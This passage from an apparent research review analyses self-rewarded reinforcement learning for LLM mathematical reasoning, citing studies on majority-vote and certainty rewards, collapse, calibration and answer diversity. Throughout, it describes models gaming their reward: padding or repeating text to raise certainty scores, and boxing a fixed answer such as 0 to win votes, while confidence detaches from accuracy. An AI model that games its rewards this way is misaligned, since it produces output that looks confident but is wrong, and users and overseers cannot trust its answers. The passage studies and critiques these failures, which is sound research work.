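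The other three columns are averages over tokens, and they rank the responses in the opposite order. The solution now ranks above the guess, as it should, but the padded version ranks above both. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so each repeated token pulls the average toward certainty without changing the solution. He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the bias toward short responses. The calculation supports this, but it also shows that dividing by length rewards padding.

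The outputs that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues print match this closely. On the continued fraction, their entropy-trained model reaches 109/33 in its third step and only has to add 109 and 33. Instead, it writes "Simplify the next fraction" and adds another layer to the fraction, which gives 360/109, then another, which gives 1,189/360. The arithmetic stays correct as the fractions grow, and the model continues until it hits the limit on response length, which was 3,072 tokens during training. The model trained on self-certainty never gets to the fraction. It writes section after section of nearly identical sentences saying that it needs to understand the problem, then mathematical concepts, operations and methods.

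These loops are hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' explanation of why self-certainty degrades slowly. The explanation is that self-certainty compares the model's distribution with a uniform one at each position, which they argue makes it less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. That may slow the decline, but self-certainty is still an average over tokens, and in the calculation above it also rewards padding. This is consistent with its collapse in other experiments.

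The explanation for majority voting is more convincing. The vote compares only final answers, so shortening or padding a response does not by itself raise the reward. The reward rises only if the model changes the answers it gives across many samples, which is presumably slower than learning to repeat a phrase.

### Other skills after collapse

A model that derives 142 and then answers 0 may still be able to do the mathematics. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with three different rewards and tested it before and after each run collapsed. The tests covered mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench), working out what short programs do (CRUX), and multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro). The table gives the percentage correct for the original model and for each run before and after collapse.

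| Test | Original model | Majority vote | Self-certainty | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.2 | 73.4 → 2.8 | 68.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.0 | 26.2 → 24.4 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 26.4 → 18.6 |
| CRUX | 38.9 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 50.8 → 31.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.1 → 50.2 | 48.8 → 29.7 | 50.2 → 28.1 |

The paper's main comparison of methods on DAPO-14k uses the scores from before collapse, so it understates how far these models eventually fell.

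All three models scored below 5% on each of the four mathematics tests, including grade-school word problems. The majority-vote model lost less than two points on each of the other tests. It stayed well above the original model on both programming tests, so it kept most of what it had gained during training. The two certainty-trained models fell sharply on the other tests and did worse than the original model on CRUX and MMLU-Pro.

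Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model exploits its reward. The majority-vote model has learned to put a fixed answer in the box, which the programming and multiple-choice tests do not use. The two certainty-trained models have learned to repeat text, a habit that carries over to any task that involves writing. On a CRUX problem shown in the paper, they repeat text as they do in mathematics, while the majority-vote model reasons coherently and gets the right answer.

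About a ninth of MMLU-Pro's questions are mathematical, and the majority-vote model answered 64% of these correctly before the collapse. Guessing would yield roughly 10%, since each question has up to ten options. A fall to that level would have lowered the model's score on the whole test by about six points, but the score dropped by only 0.9. Unless the model improved in other subjects at the same time, it must still have been solving most of the mathematics questions when it could answer with a letter.

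This is good evidence that majority-vote collapse can corrupt the final answer while leaving much of the underlying ability in place. A more direct test would be to grade the last result the model derives before the box, or to pose the same problems without asking for a box. The low scores of the certainty-trained models are harder to interpret. A model stuck in a loop can fail problems it would otherwise solve, so the scores do not establish that the ability is gone.

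Majority voting does not protect the reasoning either, since the reward depends only on the boxed answer and not on the text before it. In two of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' other majority-vote runs, with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responses became much shorter, which suggests that the derivations were starting to disappear. The random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues found after 1,200 steps could be a later stage of the same process. Their run was several times longer than those of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, but it also used a different model and training algorithm, so training length may not explain the difference in outputs.

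## Tracking individual problems as wrong answers take over

Average accuracy shows whether a model is getting better or worse overall, but not which problems it starts or stops solving correctly. To find out, several groups have tracked the same problems throughout training.

### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs, with eight responses per epoch. The reward was sequence probability averaged over tokens, not a majority vote. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it takes the most likely token at every step) was right, and whether the highest-reward response was right.

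In 22 of the 25 runs, right greedy answers stayed right, wrong ones stayed wrong, and the model simply became more confident. In the other three, the greedy answer flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. He and colleagues describe four patterns:

| Greedy answer at the start | Highest-reward response during training | Greedy answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right throughout | Right, with more confidence |
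| Wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong, with more confidence |
| Wrong | Usually right | Right |
| Right | Alternates between right and wrong | Wrong |

The highest-reward response has the largest advantage, so each update pulls the model toward it. That response can differ from the greedy one, because taking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the response with the highest average probability. Training strengthens the greedy answer if the two agree, and otherwise can change it, but only toward an answer whose response already had a high average probability. He and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the model's existing preferences rather than correcting its errors.

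The sample is small. With three flips in 25 runs, the true share of problems that flip could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The design also isolates each problem, so it cannot show how training on one problem affects another. (In separate runs, the same researchers found that training on a problem the model gets wrong can still fix its answers to others.)

### Sorting problems by outcome

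In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem during majority-vote training of three models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The models trained on the test questions without the answers, voting 64 times on each question. Across MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems near the start and kept solving them. They newly learned 0.7% of the problems and degraded on 21.6%, a ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one.

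The three models differed enormously. These are the results on MATH-500, in percent:

| Model | Already solved | Newly learned | Degraded | Pass@1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The overall figures match those from pooling all 1,590 combinations of model and problem. On that basis, about 343 combinations degraded. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of them, almost four-fifths, so the 31-to-1 ratio mostly describes that model on that benchmark.

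Lin and colleagues found the most damage where a model was moderately capable. Llama could solve almost none of the AIME 2025 problems, so few could degrade. On AMC, 12.0% of problems degraded for Llama but only 1.2% for the stronger Qwen2.5 model, which already solved many of them reliably. MATH-500 was moderately difficult for Llama, which could often find the right answer but also produced wrong answers plausible enough to win a vote.

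### What counts as degraded

The class names suggest cleaner outcomes than the definitions do. Lin and colleagues compare a problem's average share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints with its average over the last five.

| Class | Early accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below early accuracy |
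| Newly learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 |
| Marginally degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | More than 0.15 below early accuracy |
| Marginally stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | Any other value |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 |

A problem on which accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.65 counts as degraded, even though the right answer still wins the vote comfortably. It also meets the definition of "already solved", so the shares depend on which rule takes precedence. The definition of "newly learned" is much narrower. A problem that goes from 0.2 to 1.0 counts as marginally stable, and one that goes from 0 to 0.45 counts as always wrong. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500, yet only two of the 500 problems count as newly learned. The 31-to-1 ratio therefore counts losses more loosely than gains.

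Even so, accuracy probably fell sharply on most of the degraded problems. The average drop was 0.63 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen2.5, so their average final accuracy on these problems was at most 0.37 and 0.43, respectively.

### How average accuracy can rise despite the losses

Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 95% on 60 of them, falls from 60% to 10% on 20, and stays at zero on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 54% to 59%, although the model now rarely solves 20 problems it used to solve more than half the time. Lin and colleagues argue that this happened to Llama on MATH-500, where pass@1 appeared stable or rose slightly while performance got worse on more than half the problems.

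Their own figures don't quite support this. A fall of 0.63 on 53.8% of the problems lowers average accuracy by 34 points, and no other class improved enough to make up for it. Accuracy on the "already solved" class also fell, by 0.04 on average. Llama's average accuracy should therefore have dropped by about 36 points between the early and final checkpoints, but its reported pass@1 is 8 points above the original model's. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 gives a drop of about 9 points, against a reported gain of 4. Possibly the pass@1 scores come from the best checkpoint and the classes from the last ones. In that case, a curve of average accuracy over the run would have shown the drop.

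*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* provides a milder and more coherent example with the same Llama model and benchmark. Its method turns majority votes into pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers listed the problems that the original model's majority vote got right and checked how many the trained model still solved. Llama still solved only about 90% of them, even though it also solved some problems outside the list and its average accuracy rose substantially.

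With ordinary majority voting, Llama rose from 40.3% to 57.4% by the final checkpoint in that paper, so it does not always suffer large-scale degradation on MATH-500. Training settings may account for some of the difference. Lin and colleagues updated on one problem at a time and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and He and colleagues had found both choices unstable in their own sweep. The paper in which Llama improved used larger updates and a temperature of 0.8.

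### The period before a wrong answer locks in

To see when the losses happen, Lin and colleagues took the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong and measured how often the right answer won the vote at each stage of training. For Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The researchers call the early period, in which the right answer can still compete, the correct-answer extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

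During this period, each win for the wrong answer makes another more likely. Problems that degraded rarely recovered later in the run.

The flip rate is meant to detect this process without reference answers. For a single problem, it is the share of recent steps at which the pseudo-label changed. If six successive votes give 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the label changed at three of five steps, so the flip rate is 0.6. Across a training set, the flip rate is the share of problems whose label changed since the previous step. In Lin and colleagues' runs, it typically rose early in training while answers were competing, then fell sharply as the votes settled, and only afterward did pass@1 visibly drop. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's samples contained the right answer while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% did after it fell.

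A falling flip rate shows that a problem is settling on one answer, but the rate falls whether that answer is right or wrong. Researchers can therefore use it to decide when to look more closely, but not to identify which problems have settled on wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues used this signal to build a training method called TTRL-Guard. It reduces the reward when labels are unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips updates on problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. On MATH-500, it cut the share of Llama's problems that were degraded or marginally degraded from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised pass@1 from 52.1% to 57.3%.

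The timing of these improvements cannot alone establish that controlling the flips caused them, though the researchers describe it as causal evidence. The method also shrinks or skips many updates, which might slow a collapse no matter which problems it targets. Shrinking or skipping the same number of updates at random would be a useful control.

### Removing the wrong labels

A more direct test is to remove the wrong pseudo-labels and see whether the model still collapses. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, did this with three Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on DAPO-17k in three ways:

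- with reference answers
- with majority-vote pseudo-labels
- with majority-vote pseudo-labels, but giving zero weight to every problem whose pseudo-label was wrong

With ordinary voting, accuracy rose and then fell quickly. When the researchers masked the wrong labels, performance stayed stable. They found the same pattern with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and on Knights and Knaves puzzles.

The experiment supports a causal reading because the researchers changed only the suspected cause. The masked model still voted on its own answers and received rewards for agreeing with itself, so if pressure toward agreement were enough to cause collapse, masking should not have helped. Masking did help, which means wrong labels were necessary for the collapse, at least in these runs.

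Masking requires the reference answers, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a form of self-rewarded training. Because correct pseudo-labels give the same rewards as reference answers, the masked run amounts to training with reference answers on the problems the model's vote currently gets right.

Masking problems with wrong pseudo-labels also makes the training set easier, because those problems tend to be the hardest. Shafayat and colleagues had already prevented collapse by training only on easy problems, so masking alone cannot separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of difficulty.

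A second experiment by Wang and colleagues helps with this, because it keeps the difficult problems and corrects some of their labels. The researchers had a limited number of reference answers, which they used only on problems with wrong pseudo-labels. Training still collapsed when they chose those problems at random, or chose the ones with the most varied answers or the least probable responses. They substantially reduced the collapse only by correcting the labels that distorted the advantages most.

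They measure the distortion as the distance between two lists of advantages, one from the reference answer and one from the pseudo-label:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

In the earlier example, five responses end in 12 and three in 15. If the true answer is 15, every advantage has the wrong sign and the distance is 5.7. If neither answer is right, the correct advantages are all zero and the distance is 2.8. With eight responses and a wrong pseudo-label, the distance is always above 4 when at least one response is right and never above 2.8 when none is. The rule therefore uses the budget first on problems where the right answer was present but lost the vote. These are also the problems that matter in Lin and colleagues' extinction window, where the right answer can still win.

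*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) found a similar effect with self-distillation, a method in which the model learns to imitate a version of itself that has seen a response from the majority. Accuracy improved early and then declined severely. Discarding the problems whose most common answer was wrong prevented the late decline.

Training may also become unstable for reasons other than wrong labels. Without a KL penalty, some of Wang and colleagues' runs with Phi-4-mini-instruct tended to collapse even when the model was trained on reference answers.

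### The feedback loop

In Wang and colleagues' majority-vote runs, label accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. They interpret this as a loop in which wrong labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong labels. The order of events fits that interpretation, but it is weaker evidence than the masking, because label accuracy is measured on the training problems and performance on separate benchmarks, and the two may change at different speeds.

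Wang and colleagues trained for two epochs, so the model saw each problem just twice. If label accuracy keeps falling under those conditions, updates on some problems must be changing the votes on others, not only reinforcing mistakes on the same problem. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, trained on the MATH-500 problems 30 times and the AIME problems 60 times, so a wrong answer could be reinforced many times on the same problem.

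In *TRUER* (2026), 82% of the reward errors in the final part of training were wrong responses that earned a reward, and the rest were right responses that earned none. Across all the mislabeled problems, the winning wrong answer was therefore about four and a half times as common as the right one. Overall reward accuracy remained high because of lucky hits.

### Misconceptions or accidents of sampling

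A wrong answer can win a vote for two reasons. The model may favor it, in which case the error is systematic, or the model may favor the right answer but happen to produce the wrong one more often in that sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the two mathematically for problems with two possible answers. More votes reduce sampling accidents but make systematic errors more certain. The table shows how often the pseudo-label is wrong in each case:

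| Number of votes | Model gives the right answer 60% of the time | Model gives the right answer 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

When the researchers raised the number of votes from 16 to 32 and 64 on AMC problems, the pseudo-labels varied less and accuracy improved more steadily, so some of the instability came from sampling. He and colleagues saw collapse occur earlier with more responses. Systematic errors could explain this, but so could faster convergence.

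The distinction holds only while the model stays fixed. Suppose the model slightly favors the right answer, but the wrong one wins a close vote by chance. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, and after a few such accidents the model may come to favor it, in which case extra votes would confirm the error.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens. The researchers trained three models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, where the model picks a letter without writing any reasoning. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. On close questions, sampling noise in the first few votes largely settles the outcome. In one simulated example with two leading answers, the one that started second won 30% of the time. When the researchers continued training on some sets of questions for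 300 steps, the model's answer didn't change on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

Chance was only part of the explanation. Hwang and colleagues predicted the probability of each outcome before training, using the model's initial probabilities and a measurement of how an update to one answer affects the others. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The model's initial state therefore biases the contest, sometimes in favor of an answer that starts in second place. (A later section covers the mathematics of lock-in.)

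Other questions in the training set also affect the result. The initially leading answer won 68% of the time when a model was trained on 64 questions together, compared with 83% when the same kind of training covered one question at a time. Updates on other problems are therefore a third possible source of entrenched errors. In the extreme case, a collapsed model answers 0 to every question without having a separate misconception about each one.

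Some evidence for shared misconceptions comes from a setting without training. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) studied groups of language models that could see each other's answers. Groups that started mostly wrong settled on a confident wrong consensus. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, although a larger group should reduce the effect of independent random errors. Groups of different models also scored below their best member on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But these questions make systematic errors more likely, and agents that influence one another may also settle on an answer that was in the majority only by chance. The study shows that models can share misconceptions but doesn't measure how often they do so in mathematics.

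A model can also become entrenched in wrong answers that it did not strongly favor at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was only 0.8%. Label accuracy stayed close to zero throughout, while the majority share climbed toward 1 and the model's accuracy ended at zero. On problems this hard, a model's answers may be so scattered that the first one to win the vote is close to arbitrary, and calling it a misconception would overstate how strongly the model favored it.

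Repeating the same run with different random samples would help tell these cases apart. If a problem ends on the same wrong answer every time, the cause lies in the model or the training set, whereas different answers mean that sampling played a large part. Hwang and colleagues used three random seeds for their main experiments, but the answers were single letters. Lin and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, and comparing the final wrong answers across those runs would extend the test to full mathematical solutions.

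## Measurements of calibration and answer diversity

A model that converges on a wrong answer usually also becomes more confident in it. Calibration measures how far that confidence departs from accuracy, and answer diversity measures how many other answers the model can still produce.

### Calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, so that one bin might hold all the answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. ECE is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, averaged over the bins and weighted by the number of answers in each:

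$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model's most frequent answer gets 55% of the votes on every question and is right on 50% of the questions. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is |0.50 − 0.55| = 0.05. After collapse, the most frequent answer gets 100% of the votes and is right on 5% of the questions, so ECE is 0.95. When the vote is unanimous on every question, ECE equals 1 minus accuracy.

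A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

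*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for accurate confidence. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward, but AUROC, measured early in each task, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning that it rarely succeeded (5.7% of steps).

### How training removes the information in confidence

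Before training, a model's most common answer is more likely to be correct when it has more votes. *RESTRAIN* had two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer each DAPO problem 64 times, and accuracy was much lower when the majority was small.

If training makes every vote unanimous, vote counts can no longer be used to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions eight times each. On 50 of them, the leading answer gets seven votes and is right 80% of the time. On the other 50, it gets three votes and is right 20% of the time. Training then raises every leading answer to eight votes without changing which answer leads.

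| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| After training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training, with every confidence reset to 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Before training, an observer could keep only the answers with seven votes and be right 80% of the time. After training, all eight answers to each question are identical, so the observer cannot tell which half of the questions the model answered correctly. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they would be identical too. Resetting the confidence scores repairs ECE but not AUROC, so the lost information can be recovered only from the original model, if someone kept it.

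*RESTRAIN* provides indirect evidence of this loss. The method gives more weight to questions on which the model's answers agree, and it worked better with weights computed once from the original model than with weights updated during training. Yang and colleagues saw another symptom when they trained Qwen3-8B on AMC problems. The model's confidence scores drifted upward until about step 100, so the same score meant different things at different stages of training.

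Certainty rewards rely on a weaker signal. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty measures on five reasoning models, using AIME problems and difficult science questions. Every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at identifying the correct responses to a given question. For four of the five models, negative entropy was close to or below chance at identifying correct responses to a given question.

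That matters for certainty rewards because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question, where certainty is least informative. However, all five models had been through instruction or reasoning training, and base models might differ.

Certainty also depends on the kind of text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that average certainty was higher for digits, mathematical symbols, formatting and the later tokens of words split into several tokens than for ordinary words. A model can therefore raise its average certainty by changing what it writes, without reasoning any better.

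*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports self-certainty runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which certainty increased while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero. Other runs ranked the tokens in each response by certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced rapid gains followed by a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%. A possible reason for the difference is that the model is nearly certain of many tokens whether or not its reasoning is sound.

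### Calibration before and after self-rewarded training

Few studies measure calibration error before and after self-rewarded training, and apparently no published study does so for majority voting. The usual training logs still give a lower bound, because ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. With majority voting, the average reward is the average confidence in the pseudo-labels, and label accuracy is their accuracy. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run on DAPO, the reward was near 1 and the model gave the same answer to every problem, so label accuracy must have been near 0 and ECE on the training problems close to 1.

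Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed before-and-after figures in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, for a method that improved calibration in some cases. They had a frozen copy of the model write ten responses to each question and ranked the responses by confidence in the final answer, measured as the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They then trained a separate reward model to predict this ranking and used it to train the original model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The results below are in percent. ARC Easy contains multiple-choice science questions, and the other two tests contain arithmetic word problems.

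| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC Easy | 96.96 → 97.04 | 16.12 → 5.12 |
| | MultiArith | 98.12 → 98.83 | 7.43 → 7.81 |
| | GSM8K | 85.57 → 88.14 | 12.24 → 12.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiArith | 79.44 → 78.06 | 20.75 → 18.35 |
| | GSM8K | 53.67 → 58.62 | 42.86 → 41.92 |

The large improvement on ARC Easy probably came from correcting underconfidence, as might be expected of a method that favors confident answers. Gemma already got 97% of the questions right, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of the 16 points of calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On GSM8K, where both models made more mistakes, ECE barely changed.

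On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the calibration error of Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 25.12 to 19.64, while its accuracy rose by almost seven points. If the model was overconfident, the gain in accuracy alone could explain the lower error.

The training algorithm also affected calibration. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained directly on the ranked responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, ECE got worse in four of the five cases in the table.

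These results do not contradict the evidence of collapse, because the reward came from a frozen model. The model in training had to write responses that the frozen model scored highly, so it could not raise its reward just by becoming more certain. In one example from the paper, the model still gave a wrong answer after training, but its confidence had fallen from 0.993 to 0.712, whereas the usual certainty rewards would have pushed it up.

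### Fewer correct answers among many attempts

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured pass@1 and pass@16, in percent, before and after majority-vote training of Qwen3-4B-Base in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*.

| Training problems | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4 → 79.3 | 89.6 → 83.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 32.4 → 28.0 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 32.4 → 16.7 |
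| | AIME 2025 | 5.5 → 4.6 | 30.0 → 18.5 |
| | AMC | 39.3 → 43.6 | 75.2 → 65.8 |

After training, the model was more likely to solve a MATH-500 problem in one attempt, but it could solve fewer of the problems in 16 attempts. This is the expected result if training made the model's most common answer to each problem more likely and its other answers less likely.

The model trained on AIME 2024 is the clearest case. Its pass@1 and pass@16 on those 30 problems are both 16.7%, so it must have solved five of them on every attempt and the other 25 on none. The original model could solve about ten within 16 attempts, so training made the model reliable on a few problems but stopped it from solving others that it had sometimes solved before. If it also gave the same wrong answer every time to each problem it missed, as the reward encourages, its ECE would be about 0.83.

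Pass@16 did not fall in every run. After Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the MATH training set, its pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose from 8.2% to 15.6% and its pass@16 from 30.8% to 35.9%. But when the same model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, both measures on those problems ended at 20.0%.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues also measured how often at least one response was correct when the majority answer was wrong. In majority-vote training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105. With their own method, EVOL-RL, it rose from 45.3% to 55.5% over the same steps, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to easier problems leaving this group as the model improved.

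EVOL-RL still uses the majority vote, but it gives a higher reward to unusual reasoning among responses on the same side of the vote. It also adds a bonus for exploration. After training on MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% pass@1 and 93.8% pass@16 on the same problems. Voting therefore does not have to narrow the output if another part of the reward preserves variety.

Other self-rewarded methods also made outputs less diverse in the same experiment. The method from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, which rewards agreement in meaning, raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 5.5% to 9.5% but lowered pass@16 from 30.0% to 26.3%.

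Researchers can monitor diversity without reference answers by counting the distinct answers a model gives to each question. Yang and colleagues do this during training and reduce the weight of questions with very few distinct answers. Like the majority-vote reward, the count cannot distinguish a model that has learned the right answer from one that has settled on a wrong one.

### Loss of transitional words

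Diversity can also decline within a response. Zhang and colleagues counted transitional words. Some, such as "but" and "wait", often introduce a correction or a new line of reasoning, and others, such as "because", introduce an explanation. The model is often uncertain when it writes these words, so a reward for certainty discourages them. The table gives their frequency in responses to MATH500 during self-certainty training.

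| Training step | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. At first, the model hesitates so much that it may run out of space before giving an answer. Training makes it more direct, but eventually it commits to its first idea without checking it. Their counts for Qwen2.5-3B fit the first half of this account. Over the first 20 steps, responses in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3, while right answers in any format hardly changed (291 and 289). By step 40, right answers had fallen to 261 or 235, depending on whether the paper's category counts or its totals are correct.

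The second half has less support. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of transitional words stopped falling at around step 20, roughly when Zhang and colleagues say accuracy generally began to decline, so it cannot explain that decline. The frequency is also an indirect sign of overconfidence, since counting words does not compare confidence with accuracy.

### Comparison with reference-answer training

Training on correct answers also makes models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error, which is ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They used this measure because ordinary ECE can fall just because accuracy improves.

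*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. AUROC for detecting errors was 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.809 after GRPO and 0.785 after DPO. GRPO reduced ECE, but only because the model became more accurate.

Training also narrows the model's output. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of each wrong response before and after GRPO training on DAPO with ground-truth answers, and found that a substantial fraction had become much more likely. The paper also cites earlier findings that models trained this way do worse than their base models at pass@k when $k$ is large.

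Zhou, Liang and colleagues point out that accuracy is just as high when several correct responses share the probability as when one has all of it. The objective therefore allows narrowing but doesn't require it, so the cause must be how training proceeds. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to the objective, arguing that accuracy is highest when one correct response has all the probability.

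GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may cause part of the overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested this on synthetic data with random outcomes, where the model had to predict probabilities. With the division, ECE was 0.239 and AUROC was 0.750. Without it, ECE was 0.002 and AUROC was 0.823, while accuracy was 0.751 either way. Many self-rewarded experiments use GRPO and may have the same problem. But removing the division would not fix majority voting, because unanimous answers would still receive the highest reward.

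In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of self-reward by changing only the reward between training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. One run used test results as the reward, which is the programming equivalent of reference answers, and four used certainty rewards. The table compares the models after 100 steps.

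| Measure | Early in training | Test results | Certainty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6–36.2 |
| Response length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Density of reasoning tokens | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2–5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

Certainty rewards account for most of the change in every row. At step 105, the model trained on test results was also better than the one trained on self-certainty at giving right solutions higher certainty than wrong ones. Diversity also fell. With one of the certainty rewards, pass@32 on AIME 2024 dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty training made Qwen2.5-3B's responses longer than reference-answer training did, so certainty rewards do not always shorten responses.

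The closest equivalent for majority voting is Yang and colleagues' comparison on AIME 2024, in which agreement rose much faster with voted labels than with true labels.

The difference comes from how each reward scores wrong answers. Reference-answer training never gives a wrong response a positive advantage, so confidence in wrong answers can grow only as a side effect of other updates, such as those on similar problems. Majority voting reinforces wrong answers directly when they win the vote, and a certainty reward does the same for any wrong response that is more certain than the group's average.

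## Comparisons between weaker, stronger and already tuned models

How much a model gains from self-rewarded training, and how soon it fails, depends heavily on the starting model. Researchers have compared models of different sizes and families, as well as base models, which have only been through pretraining, and tuned models, which have had further training on instructions or worked solutions. At first the results look contradictory, because tuned models gain almost nothing in one prominent study but take the longest to fail in another.

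### Early gains from better formatting

Zhang and colleagues trained five Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with three certainty rewards and tested them every 20 steps. They conclude that base models generally improve for about 20 steps and then decline, while tuned models gain little or get worse. The table shows the MATH500 accuracy, in percent, of one base model and its tuned version during self-certainty training.

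| Training step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 |
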